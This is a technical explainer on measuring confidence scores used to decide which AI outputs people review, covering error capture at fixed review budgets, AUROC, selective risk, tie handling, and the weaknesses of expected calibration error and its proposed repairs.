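# Metrics for uncertainty when confidence is used to allocate human review

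## What has to be measured when confidence decides which outputs people check?

AI systems that answer questions, label comments or read documents often produce more outputs than people have time to check. A common approach is to give each output a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. People check the outputs with the lowest scores, and the rest are released without review. The score does not have to be a probability, because it is only used to rank the outputs.

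Using confidence to allocate review works only as well as the scores separate wrong outputs from correct ones. Reviewers can correct a wrong output with a low score, but a confident error, which is a wrong output with a high score, tends to reach the user unchecked. Anyone choosing between two scoring methods therefore needs to measure how good each one is, and common measures can rank them differently.

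*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the workflow for moderating online comments. A model predicts whether each comment is toxic and computes a review score for it. The system ranks the comments by that score, sends a pre-set number to human moderators, and keeps the model's prediction for the rest. The review budget, b, is the fraction of outputs that people can check. Coverage, 1 − b, is the fraction that goes out without review. The error rate, e, is the fraction of all outputs that are wrong before review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation for language model assistants, where every wrong answer ranked below the cutoff goes uncorrected.

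The choice of score can greatly change how much people have to review. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians check a language model's decisions about when patients moved from one line of therapy to the next. Reducing the remaining error to 5% required reviewing 81.9% of the cohort in random order, 62.2% when starting with the cases where the model reported the lowest confidence, and 44.6% with a selection method built for the task.

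*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups language models' confidence scores into probability-based, consistency-based and verbalised confidence. Probability-based scores combine the probabilities that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. Consistency-based scores measure how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times, and verbalised confidence is how sure the model says it is when asked. A developer with access to the model's internals can also train an error detector. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, agreement between samples and internal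 probes "do not behave like interchangeable readings of one quantity", so each has to be tested separately.

### From rejection to review

The idea that a machine should hold back its doubtful outputs goes back to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which treated the reading of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow minimised the expected cost of the system's decisions or, as an alternative, the error rate for a given rejection rate. The second approach is the earliest form of a fixed review budget. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection.

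Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, worked on hand-printed forms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where doubtful readings were meant to go to a human transcriber. They noted that each extra rejection adds typing, which the machine was supposed to reduce. They also compared two ways of choosing what to reject: a simple threshold on the recogniser's strongest output, and a second neural network trained to accept or reject each reading. They expected the second network to be more accurate, but their tests did not show that it was.

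*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes of doubt, either of which is a reason to pass a case to a human expert. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, as with a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8. The second is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data.

The current name for the subject, selective classification, comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a system by its coverage and by its risk, meaning the average loss on the outputs it accepts, and they study how much of one a system must give up to improve the other. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the approach to deep networks. In their method the user names a tolerable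 error rate, and an algorithm looks for a confidence threshold that meets it with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee 2% error with probability 99.9% while the network still answered for almost 60% of the test images. (An error here means that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses.)

Geifman and El-Yaniv fix the error rate and accept whatever coverage results. A team with a set number of reviewers instead has a fixed coverage and wants to lower the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, formalised both versions alongside Chow's cost-based one and proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The system accepts an output when its expected loss is below a threshold, rejects it when the loss is above, and may have to choose at random among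 outputs exactly at the threshold. They knew of no earlier formal definition of the fixed-coverage version, though the abstract of Chow's 1957 paper mentions minimising error at a given rejection rate.

With a fixed budget, the score only has to rank outputs correctly by expected loss. Nobody needs to work out a threshold in advance, because reviewers can start with the outputs with the highest expected loss and stop when their time runs out. The cost-based rule also requires accurate estimates of expected loss, because someone has to compare each output's expected loss with the cost of rejecting it.

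### Three questions about one score

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 100, so b and e are both 0.10. Here are three scores someone might use to sort the answers.

| Score | Value given | Answers | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0% |
| B | 0.55 | 100 | 60 | 40.0% |
| B | 0.65 | 900 | 40 | 95.6% |
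| C | low tier | 300 | 90 | 70.0% |
| C | high tier | 700 | 10 | 98.6% |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a predictor as calibrated when the share of correct answers at each level of confidence equals that level, so that answers given with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Score A is perfectly calibrated, since every answer has confidence 0.90 and 90% of the answers are correct. But it is useless for choosing which answers to check, because all 1,000 are tied. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Score B is poorly calibrated. Its 0.55 answers are right only 40% of the time and its 0.65 answers almost 96% of the time, so it would have a high expected calibration error, the usual summary of such gaps. Score C has labels instead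 of numbers, so its calibration can't be measured until somebody assigns a probability to each tier.

Ranking quality is how well a confidence score places wrong outputs below correct ones, regardless of its numerical values. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that an ideal confidence function needs to supply only a coherent ranking, not absolute probabilities. The standard measure is the error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half.

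With 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, the example has 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Under score A every pair is a tie, and ties count for half, so the AUROC is 0.50. Under score B, 860 correct answers get higher scores than 60 wrong ones, which puts 51,600 pairs in the right order. Adding half of the 36,800 ties gives 70,000 out of 90,000, or 0.78. The same count for score C gives 75,000, or 0.83, so C ranks the answers better than B.

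Error capture, C(b), is the share of all errors that fall among the outputs reviewed within the available budget. (Park and colleagues report the complement, the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews.) Under score A, reviewers are drawing at random and can expect to find 10 of the 100 errors. Under score B, they read exactly the 100 answers marked 0.55 and find 60. Under score C, the low tier holds 300 answers, and they have time to read only 100. If they choose those at random, they can expect to find 30 errors, half as many as with B, even though C has the better AUROC.

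If the same team can do 300 reviews, the order reverses, although neither score has changed. Reviewing the whole low tier of score C now catches 90 errors, while B catches its 60 plus about 9 more from a random draw among the answers marked 0.65. AUROC counts every pair of answers equally, wherever in the list they fall, but a fixed budget cuts the list at one place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evaluation at a single working point, which suits a particular application, from evaluation over all thresholds, which suits developing and comparing methods in general. A team with a known number of reviewers is at a working point, while one whose staffing varies from week to week is somewhere in between and would want to know the capture at several budgets.

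Real confidence scores can also produce large blocks of tied answers. Wang took questions from FinQA, a benchmark about company filings, that a language model had already answered, and had the model answer each one eight more times. The score was the share of new answers that matched the original, so it could take only nine values. To save computing time, Wang did this for every wrong answer but only 1,500 randomly chosen correct ones, then weighted the results to represent the full set. For one model, Qwen3-8B, all eight new answers matched the original in 82% of cases. About 30% of the model's original answers were wrong, and wrong answers with full agreement made up 19% of all answers. A team that used agreement alone to decide what to review first would see a little over a third of the errors before reaching the answers tied at full agreement, nearly a quarter of which were wrong. Wang's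 probe produces a finer-grained score. With enough reviewer time to check 20% of the answers, it selected 45% of the errors for review, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

### Two simplifications

The counts above assume that reviewers correct every error they see and that all errors matter equally. Kivlichan and colleagues make both assumptions, and are open about the first, calling their moderator an "oracle". These assumptions simplify the arithmetic, but both are false in most settings where people would want to use it.

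*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple rule that drops both. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss if an error gets through, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the output is still wrong after review. Releasing the output costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is worth it only when

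q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose a review costs c = 1 and leaves a chance of error r = 2%. If a mistake costs L = 50, review is worthwhile for any output whose probability q of being correct is below 0.96. If a mistake costs 5, the cutoff drops to 0.78. An output with a 90% chance of being correct should therefore be reviewed in the first case but not the second, so no single confidence threshold works for both. When r is zero and L and c are the same for every output, the right policy is to check the outputs with the lowest confidence first.

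Park and colleagues tested how much the assumption about reviewers can matter. They built 720 answers from public question sets, deliberately made half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked the answers by estimated risk of error. The other multiplied that risk by how easily a reviewer could repair the error and by how much harm it would do. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, so they caught nearly the same share of errors. But the risk queue caught about 43 errors that could be repaired with the available evidence, and the other queue caught about 102. The study used a rule to decide which errors counted as repairable and involved no human reviewers, so the size of the gap in practice is unknown.

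The second queue repaired more mistakes but left more harm unreviewed when errors were weighted by severity, because several of the worst kinds of error, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence, were also among the hardest to repair. An operator who cares mainly about serious errors, meaning those whose harm exceeds a level set in advance, might well prefer the queue that repairs fewer mistakes.

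## How is the share of errors caught by a fixed review budget calculated?

To calculate error capture, an evaluator needs a sample of outputs that someone has already marked right or wrong. The evaluator sorts them by confidence, takes the lowest-scoring fraction b, counts the errors in that group, and divides by the number of errors in the whole sample. With N outputs, W of them wrong, and M = bN reviews that reach K of the wrong ones,

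C(b) = K / W.

In the running example, where N is 1,000 and W and M are both 100, the share is again 10% for score A, 60% for score B and 30% for score C. Gulati and Wunder (2026) call this share error recall in *Auditing the Judge*, and Kivlichan and colleagues call it review effectiveness.

The procedure works only if reviewers can wait for the whole batch before they start. If outputs have to go out one at a time, the operator must set a confidence threshold beforehand, and the number of outputs below it will vary. Gulati and Wunder had a similar problem with thresholds when comparing two ways of spotting wrong answers to maths problems. One was the probability that a language model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is right, and the other was a probe trained on the model's internal activations during the same check. In an earlier analysis, they had chosen thresholds that gave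 the two scores equal precision on the training data. Precision can differ on new data, so the recalls weren't comparable. They then gave both scores the same number of reviews instead.

### One count, several rates

For a given model, sample and budget, K is the only number that depends on the confidence score. Review precision, the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, is K/M. Selective risk, the error rate among the outputs released without review, is (W − K)/(N − M). Writing W as eN, M as bN and K as C(b)·eN gives

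review precision = e·C(b) / b

selective risk = e·(1 − C(b)) / (1 − b).

With 100 reviews, the three scores come out as follows.

| Score | Errors found | Error capture | Review precision | Selective risk | Accuracy after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 91% |
| B | 60 | 60% | 60% | 4.4% | 96% |
| C | 30 | 30% | 30% | 7.8% | 93% |

Capture and precision are equal here only because there are as many reviews as errors. With 200 reviews allocated by score B, reviewers would find about 64 errors, for a capture of 64% and a precision of 32%.

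If score B catches more errors than score C with the same review budget, it also wastes fewer reviews and leaves a lower error rate among released answers, so these three results are a single finding. Gulati and Wunder prove the formula for selective risk and also conclude that recall and residual risk "are not independent evidence". The formula is still useful for checking published results. If a paper's capture, error rate and selective risk don't satisfy it, either there is a mistake or the numbers come from different samples.

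A gain in capture lowers selective risk more when the model makes more errors. When one score replaces another on the same outputs, selective risk falls by e/(1 − b) times the gain in capture, where e is the overall error rate and b is the share of outputs reviewed. In Gulati and Wunder's tests with 5% review, the probe caught 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own judgment when Gemma 3 12B answered grade-school maths questions, and the error rate among unreviewed answers fell by 1.44 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, capture rose by only 10.7 points, but the error rate fell by 2.01 points. Llama was wrong on about 18% of the questions and Gemma on 6%, so each point of capture removed about three times as many errors for Llama.

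Kivlichan and colleagues wanted a measure of the whole system, model and moderators together. Their oracle-model collaborative accuracy is the accuracy of the final labels when a moderator who is always right checks a fraction b of the comments and the model's prediction stands for the rest. A final label is correct if the model was right, or if it was wrong and the comment went to review. Adding the two shares gives

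combined accuracy = model accuracy + b × review precision.

For score B, the combined system's accuracy is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.96. This accuracy can therefore improve because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it is better at identifying the ones it makes. In the moderation experiment, one method sometimes had the best review precision but never produced the best combined system.

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the class a model is meant to detect is rare. In the news-site data used by Kivlichan and colleagues, about 2.5% of comments are toxic, so a model that labelled every comment harmless would be 97.5% accurate before any review. They therefore prefer a version of the metric based on AUROC, which varies the score above which the model labels a comment toxic while the moderator corrects the same reviewed comments each time. This version can't be calculated from K alone,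 because it also depends on how well the model ranks the unreviewed comments by toxicity.

The formula for combined accuracy is also easy to adjust for reviewers who miss errors. If they correct 80% of the errors they see and never make a correct answer wrong, the gain for score B shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. Error capture doesn't change, because it counts the errors that reach the queue, whether or not reviewers correct them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that its capture figures measure neither corrections nor reviewers' time.

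### Ties at the cutoff

When many outputs have the same confidence score, sorting by confidence doesn't settle which of them to review. Such ties are common when a language model states its confidence as a number. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence values across the dataset, and it gave more than half of the outputs exactly 95%. A threshold could set aside 23.6% or 39.7% of the outputs for review, but no share in between. A team able to check 30% would have to review the 23.6% with the lowest confidence and then pick about two in five of the outputs tied at the next value.

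The usual solution is to assume that reviewers pick at random among the tied outputs, and to report the expected result. Suppose the cutoff falls inside a group of T tied outputs, of which W_T are wrong. If W_L errors have lower scores than the group, and j reviews are left when reviewers reach it, then

C(b) = (W_L + j × W_T / T) / W.

For score C with 100 reviews, W_L is 0 and j is 100, so the expected share is (0 + 100 × 90/300)/100 = 30%. A single random draw would usually find between 23 and 37 errors. Both Gulati and Wunder, and Pan and colleagues, calculate the expectation exactly instead of simulating it.

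Leaving the choice among tied items to the sorting software is risky because many sorting routines keep them in their original order, so the result depends on how the file was arranged. For score C, the calculation would find 90 errors in 100 reviews if the file listed the low tier's wrong answers first, and none if it listed them last. Ties can also cause problems for definitions that use a cutoff value. In the definition by Kivlichan and colleagues, a comment goes to a moderator only if its uncertainty is strictly above the cutoff. Applied to score C at a 10% budget, that rule would send no answers to review, because the 300 most uncertain answers all sit exactly at the cutoff. Kivlichan and colleagues' own scores came from continuous probabilities, where exact ties are rare.

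It is better to have fewer ties in the first place. When a model states a confidence of 95%, it has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average value for each digit, which turned the eight confidence values into 630. They then had to set aside 28.1% of outputs to reach 98% accuracy on the rest, compared with 39.7% when using the stated values. The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

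### When errors outnumber reviews

Each review can catch at most one error, so when there are more errors than reviews, error capture can't exceed b/e, however good the score is. This limit explains why the two review queues that Park and colleagues compared caught nearly the same share of errors. With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, neither queue could have caught more than 40%, and both came close, so the similarity of their results is little evidence of which one ranks errors better.

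A low capture rate can thus be the best possible. With a 5% budget, Gulati and Wunder's probe caught 10.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, and 48.7% of Gemma's on the grade-school questions. Llama was wrong on 49.4% of the MATH problems, so 10.1% was the most that a 5% budget could catch, and practically every answer sent to review was wrong. For Gemma, the probe found 39 of the 80 errors in 66 reviews, while a perfect ordering would have found 66.

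When errors outnumber reviews, dividing capture by its ceiling of b/e gives e·C(b)/b, which is review precision. Precision is then easier to interpret than capture. On Llama's MATH answers, the model's own judgment caught 8.0% of the errors and the probe caught 10.1%, but about a fifth of the reviews the model's judgment selected went to correct answers, compared with almost none of the probe's. When reviews outnumber errors, precision can't exceed e/b. If a team reviews 200 answers and only 100 errors exist, its precision can't exceed 50%, even if it captures 100% of the errors.

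### Comparing models of different accuracy

When two models are compared, the one with higher error capture and review precision can still leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose a second model answers the same 1,000 questions and gets only 50 wrong, and 100 reviews guided by its confidence catch 20 of those errors. Its error capture is 40% and its review precision is 20%, while the first model with score B achieves 60% on both. But the second model leaves 30 errors uncorrected, and the first leaves 40.

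Systems should be compared by the errors left after review as a share of all outputs, e·(1 − C(b)). Combined accuracy is 1 minus this share, and selective risk ranks systems the same way when budgets are equal. In the example, the second model has fewer errors left as long as review guided by its confidence score catches more than 20% of its errors, which is only twice what random review would catch.

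Review precision is especially misleading here because a model can score higher by making more errors. Under random review, precision equals the error rate, so a model with a 30% error rate and a useless confidence score has the same precision as the first model with score C.

Capture, by contrast, tends to fall as errors become more common, because the extra errors with low scores use up reviews and reviewers don't get as far up the list. Park and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the budget at 20%. Their risk-based queue caught 84.5% of the errors when 5% of the answers were wrong and 72% when 20% were. The ceiling doesn't explain this drop, since there were enough reviews to catch every error at both rates. A capture figure from one task therefore can't be applied to another without checking how often the model was wrong on each.

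Even on one task, the error rate depends on which outputs the evaluator counts. Gulati and Wunder left out 534 of Llama's 5,000 MATH outputs because these hit the length limit before giving a final answer. Counting them as wrong would have raised the error rate from 49.4% to 54.8%. Gulati and Wunder point out that such outputs might be easy to detect, so it isn't clear which score the exclusion favoured.

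### Drawing the curve

Since the best score can change with the budget, it makes sense to calculate capture for every budget the team might realistically have. Random review catches a share b of the errors on average, so a useful score must do better than that. A perfect ordering puts every error first and catches b/e of them until none are left, which is the most any score can achieve. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) also uses random selection as the comparison for a language model's least confident outputs. Park and colleagues report results for budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, alongside random and ideal orderings.

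For the running example, the expected number of errors found, out of 100, is:

| Reviews | Random order (score A) | Score B | Score C | Perfect order |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| 200 | 20 | 64 | 60 | 100 |
| 300 | 30 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| 400 | 40 | 73 | 91 | 100 |

The curves for scores B and C cross at about 217 reviews. A team that expects to do 80 to 150 reviews can choose B without knowing its exact budget, but a team that expects to do 150 to 300 has a harder choice because the crossing falls within that range.

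Points on such a curve aren't always independent evidence. Pan and colleagues compared ways of queueing 26,710 verdicts that a simple rule had computed from people's ratings on four criteria. The 487 verdicts that were the opposite of the person's own overall choice counted as errors. One queue put 2,222 verdicts in a single tied group at the front, including 263 of the errors. It caught 6.5% of the errors at a 1% budget, 13.0% at 2%, 32.5% at 5% and 54.0% at 8.3%. These four results lie on a straight line because they are all random draws from the same group, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as independent confirmations. A queue based on a statistical model fitted to earlier verdicts caught almost exactly the same share at 8.3% but twice as much at 1%, so a test at only the larger budget would have made the two queues look equal.

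When a group of outputs shares the same confidence score, a straight line across the group is correct on a plot of error capture, because random draws from the group find errors at a constant average rate. The same line is wrong on a plot of the accuracy of the remaining outputs, and Merdjanovska and colleagues found that it makes scores with few distinct values look better than they are. This matters even more for the areas under such curves.

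A curve can also show how much review it takes to reach a given target. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) plots accuracy against the share of items that people review. For FOLIO, a set of logical reasoning problems, people had to review 20% of the items to reach 90% accuracy with the paper's queue, compared with 61% and 76% with two baselines.

The slope matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more reviews. With score B, nearly all the errors found in 200 reviews turned up in the first 100, and the second 100 found only about four more. Precision averaged 32% over the 200 reviews, but that average is weak evidence for adding staff. With score C, the second 100 would have found 30 errors.

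## What does expected calibration error measure, and what are its flaws?

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the outputs into groups with similar confidence, known as bins. In each bin, the evaluator takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs, and drops the sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. With N outputs in total and n_m of them in bin m,

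ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

In the running example, score A is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. Score B marks 100 answers 0.55, of which 40% are right, and 900 answers 0.65, of which 95.6% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.306, so B's ECE is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.306, or about 0.29. By this measure B is far worse than A, although using B to choose 100 answers for review catches far more errors.

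The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) comes from a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the practice of grouping forecasts and comparing each group with what happened to weather forecasters' tables from 1920. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used ECE as its main measure and found that modern networks were overconfident. On one set of small photographs, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Most researchers now use 15 bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020).

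### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a fourth score, D, gives 500 of the 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.88 and the other 500 a confidence of 0.92. The answers at 0.88 include 10 errors, so they are right 98% of the time, while those at 0.92 include 90 errors and are right 82% of the time. D is therefore underconfident by 0.10 in the first group and overconfident by 0.10 in the second.

With ten equal-width bins, there is a boundary at 0.90 and the ECE is 0.10. With 15 bins, all the answers fall between 0.867 and 0.933, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the ECE is 0.10 again. D is also worse than random selection for choosing what to review, since the wrong answers tend to have the higher score. The first 100 reviews would find about two errors, compared with ten for a random draw.

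Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can only lower the measured error when data are unlimited, and that it can hide almost all of it. For any set of bins, they could construct a case where the binned error was 0 and the true error at least 0.49. They also measured a real image classifier on 25,000 photographs after adjusting its confidence. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. (They averaged squared gaps and took the square root, and found the same pattern with ordinary ECE.)

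The choice of bins can also change which of two models looks better calibrated, according to two earlier studies cited in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022). Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) warn in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* that this freedom lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident. They worry about this most where regulators want one standard for everyone.

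### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer outputs in each bin, so the share of correct outputs in a bin differs more from the true rate by chance. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, these chance differences add up instead of canceling out.

Sampling noise alone can give a perfectly calibrated score an ECE of about 0.03 when it should be zero. If 1,000 outputs with confidences near 0.9 are split into 15 bins of about 67 each, the share correct in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 67), or 0.037. Its average distance from the true rate is about 0.8 times that, which gives the ECE of 0.03. Halving this noise takes four times as many outputs.

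Roelofs and colleagues measured the upward bias in ECE by simulating outputs that resembled those of real image classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a further simulation, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 outputs, and with fewer than 500, a test could reliably detect only errors above 10%. The bias also led to poor choices of recalibration method. When they used standard ECE to pick the best of three methods for each of ten models, it picked the same method as their best estimate of the true error only three times.

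Collecting more data doesn't help if the number of bins grows just as fast. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues proved that when the number of outputs per bin stays limited, the expected error of a perfectly calibrated score never falls below a fixed positive value. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that for the squared version of ECE, the noise is at most the number of bins divided by the number of outputs. It also restates a theorem that every estimator of ECE is badly wrong for some data, however large the sample, unless something limits how irregularly accuracy can vary with confidence.

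A published ECE can be too low because miscalibration in opposite directions cancels out, or too high because of noise, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. A perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 0.03 when measured on 1,000 outputs, so that score is weak evidence that a model is worse calibrated than one with an ECE of 0.02.

### Large jumps from tiny changes

Even with unlimited data and no bins, a small change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE. Suppose half of a system's answers are right and every answer has a confidence of 0.50. The ECE is 0. If the confidence of every wrong answer then falls to 0.49 and that of every right answer rises to 0.51, the ECE jumps to 0.49. The answers at 0.49 are never right and those at 0.51 always are, so both groups have a gap of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy.

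No confidence moved by more than 0.01, but the ECE went from perfect to terrible. The same change took the confidence score from useless for review to ideal, because every wrong answer now comes before every right one. Błasiok and colleagues use an almost identical example and point out that the ECE also depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.50 and gives an ECE of 0.49, while an odd number such as 15 puts all the answers in the middle bin and gives 0.

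When a model's confidence can take any value, nearly every output has a different one, as in the example. Błasiok and colleagues expect unbinned ECE to greatly overstate how far such a model is from being calibrated.

### Direction and cost

ECE drops the sign of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, as *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* notes in a study of genetic mutations. If 90% of answers are right, a score that is always 0.82 and one that is always 0.98 both have an ECE of 0.08. In the earlier cost rule example with an expensive mistake, review was worthwhile for any answer with less than a 0.96 chance of being correct. A team applying that cutoff would check every answer if the score were always 0.82 and none if it were always 0.98.

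*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of AI for reading tissue images, adds two numbers that show the direction of miscalibration and need no bins. Both come from a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the stated probability. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. The intercept, fitted with the slope held at 1, is positive when the outcome happens more often than predicted. For the two constant scores, the intercept would be +0.68 and −1.69.

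ECE also weights every output equally, however serious an error would be. If 20 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.99 and 10 of those 20 are wrong, they add only about 0.01 to the ECE when they are in their own bin. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which would be at least 0.49 here. But the bin with the largest gap may just be the one with the fewest outputs.

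### Repairs to ECE

The simplest repair is to give each bin the same number of outputs. Neural networks often assign very high confidence to most outputs, which leaves the lower equal-width bins nearly empty and therefore noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins consistently reduced the bias. But equal-mass bins don't suit scores with many ties, because the boundaries have to split outputs with identical confidence. When a language model states only eight different values, as in the film-review test described earlier, it makes more sense to give each value its own bin, so that overconfidence at one value can't cancel underconfidence at another.

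Debiased estimators square the gap in each bin and subtract the part expected from sampling noise. The expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the accuracy, which can be estimated from the same data as accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1), where n is the number of outputs in the bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this correction, the sample needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. This makes finer bins practical, but errors can still cancel within each bin.

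Roelofs and colleagues proposed another estimator, which adds equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It had the least bias on realistic simulated data, and using it led to the right recalibration method for seven of the ten models instead of three. However, it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is what a review team needs to check. On score D, accuracy falls between the first two bins, so the estimator would go back to a single bin and give an error of 0.

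Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins by sorting the outputs by confidence and keeping a running total of the differences between outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and confidence, divided by N. Their measure is the highest point of this total minus the lowest. For score B, the total falls to −0.015 over the first 100 answers and then rises to 0.26, so the measure is 0.275. It has no settings that someone could change to improve the result.

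Smooth ECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with a moving weighted average. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence, giving the most weight to outputs with nearby scores. It then averages the absolute values of these results over the whole scale. The amount of smoothing matters as much as bin width would, but the user doesn't choose it. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method uses the amount of smoothing that equals the resulting smooth ECE. In the example with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51, this nearly removes the jump, giving about 0.06 instead of 0.49.

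Błasiok and colleagues propose that all these measures should approximate the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the score perfectly calibrated. In the same example the distance is about 0.01, because moving every confidence back to 0.50 is enough. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely. It also proves that the sample needed to estimate the distance grows with the number of possible inputs.

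Smooth ECE is a practical substitute because Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that it bounds the distance from calibration both above and below. To keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. The total is an upper bound on the distance, but a loose one, since with 15 bins the added width alone is 0.067.

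The newest repair, Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, compares each output with its neighbour. After sorting by confidence, it calculates

(1 / N) × Σ (y_i − s_i)(y_{i+1} − s_{i+1}),

where s is the confidence and y is the outcome. Two neighbours have almost the same confidence, so they should have almost the same true gap. Their chance deviations are independent and cancel on average, which leaves the square of the gap. For score D the result is about 0.01, whose square root is the correct 0.10. On average rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls far short only when the gap swings up and down very quickly along the confidence scale.

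Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on simulated data and on four models that label product reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. It was closer to the reference value than binned estimates, whose accuracy depended heavily on the number of bins. Ten bins worked well for two of the review models but not for the other two, and one bin for every 20 outputs gave estimates that stayed too high. The reference value for the review models was itself a debiased binned estimate, from 50,000 reviews, so the simulations are the cleaner test. RankECE still has the jump described above because it estimates ECE itself. Despite its name, it doesn't measure ranking quality either, because it sorts the outputs only to find neighbours.

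None of these repairs makes ECE measure how well a score ranks answers. Score A can't rank answers at all, and its distance from calibration is 0. Score D ranks answers backwards, but moving all its confidences to 0.90 would make it perfectly calibrated, so its distance is at most 0.02. The score with values of 0.49 and 0.51 ranks perfectly, and its distance is about 0.01. These distances are nearly the same, but reviewers would check very different answers depending on which score they used.

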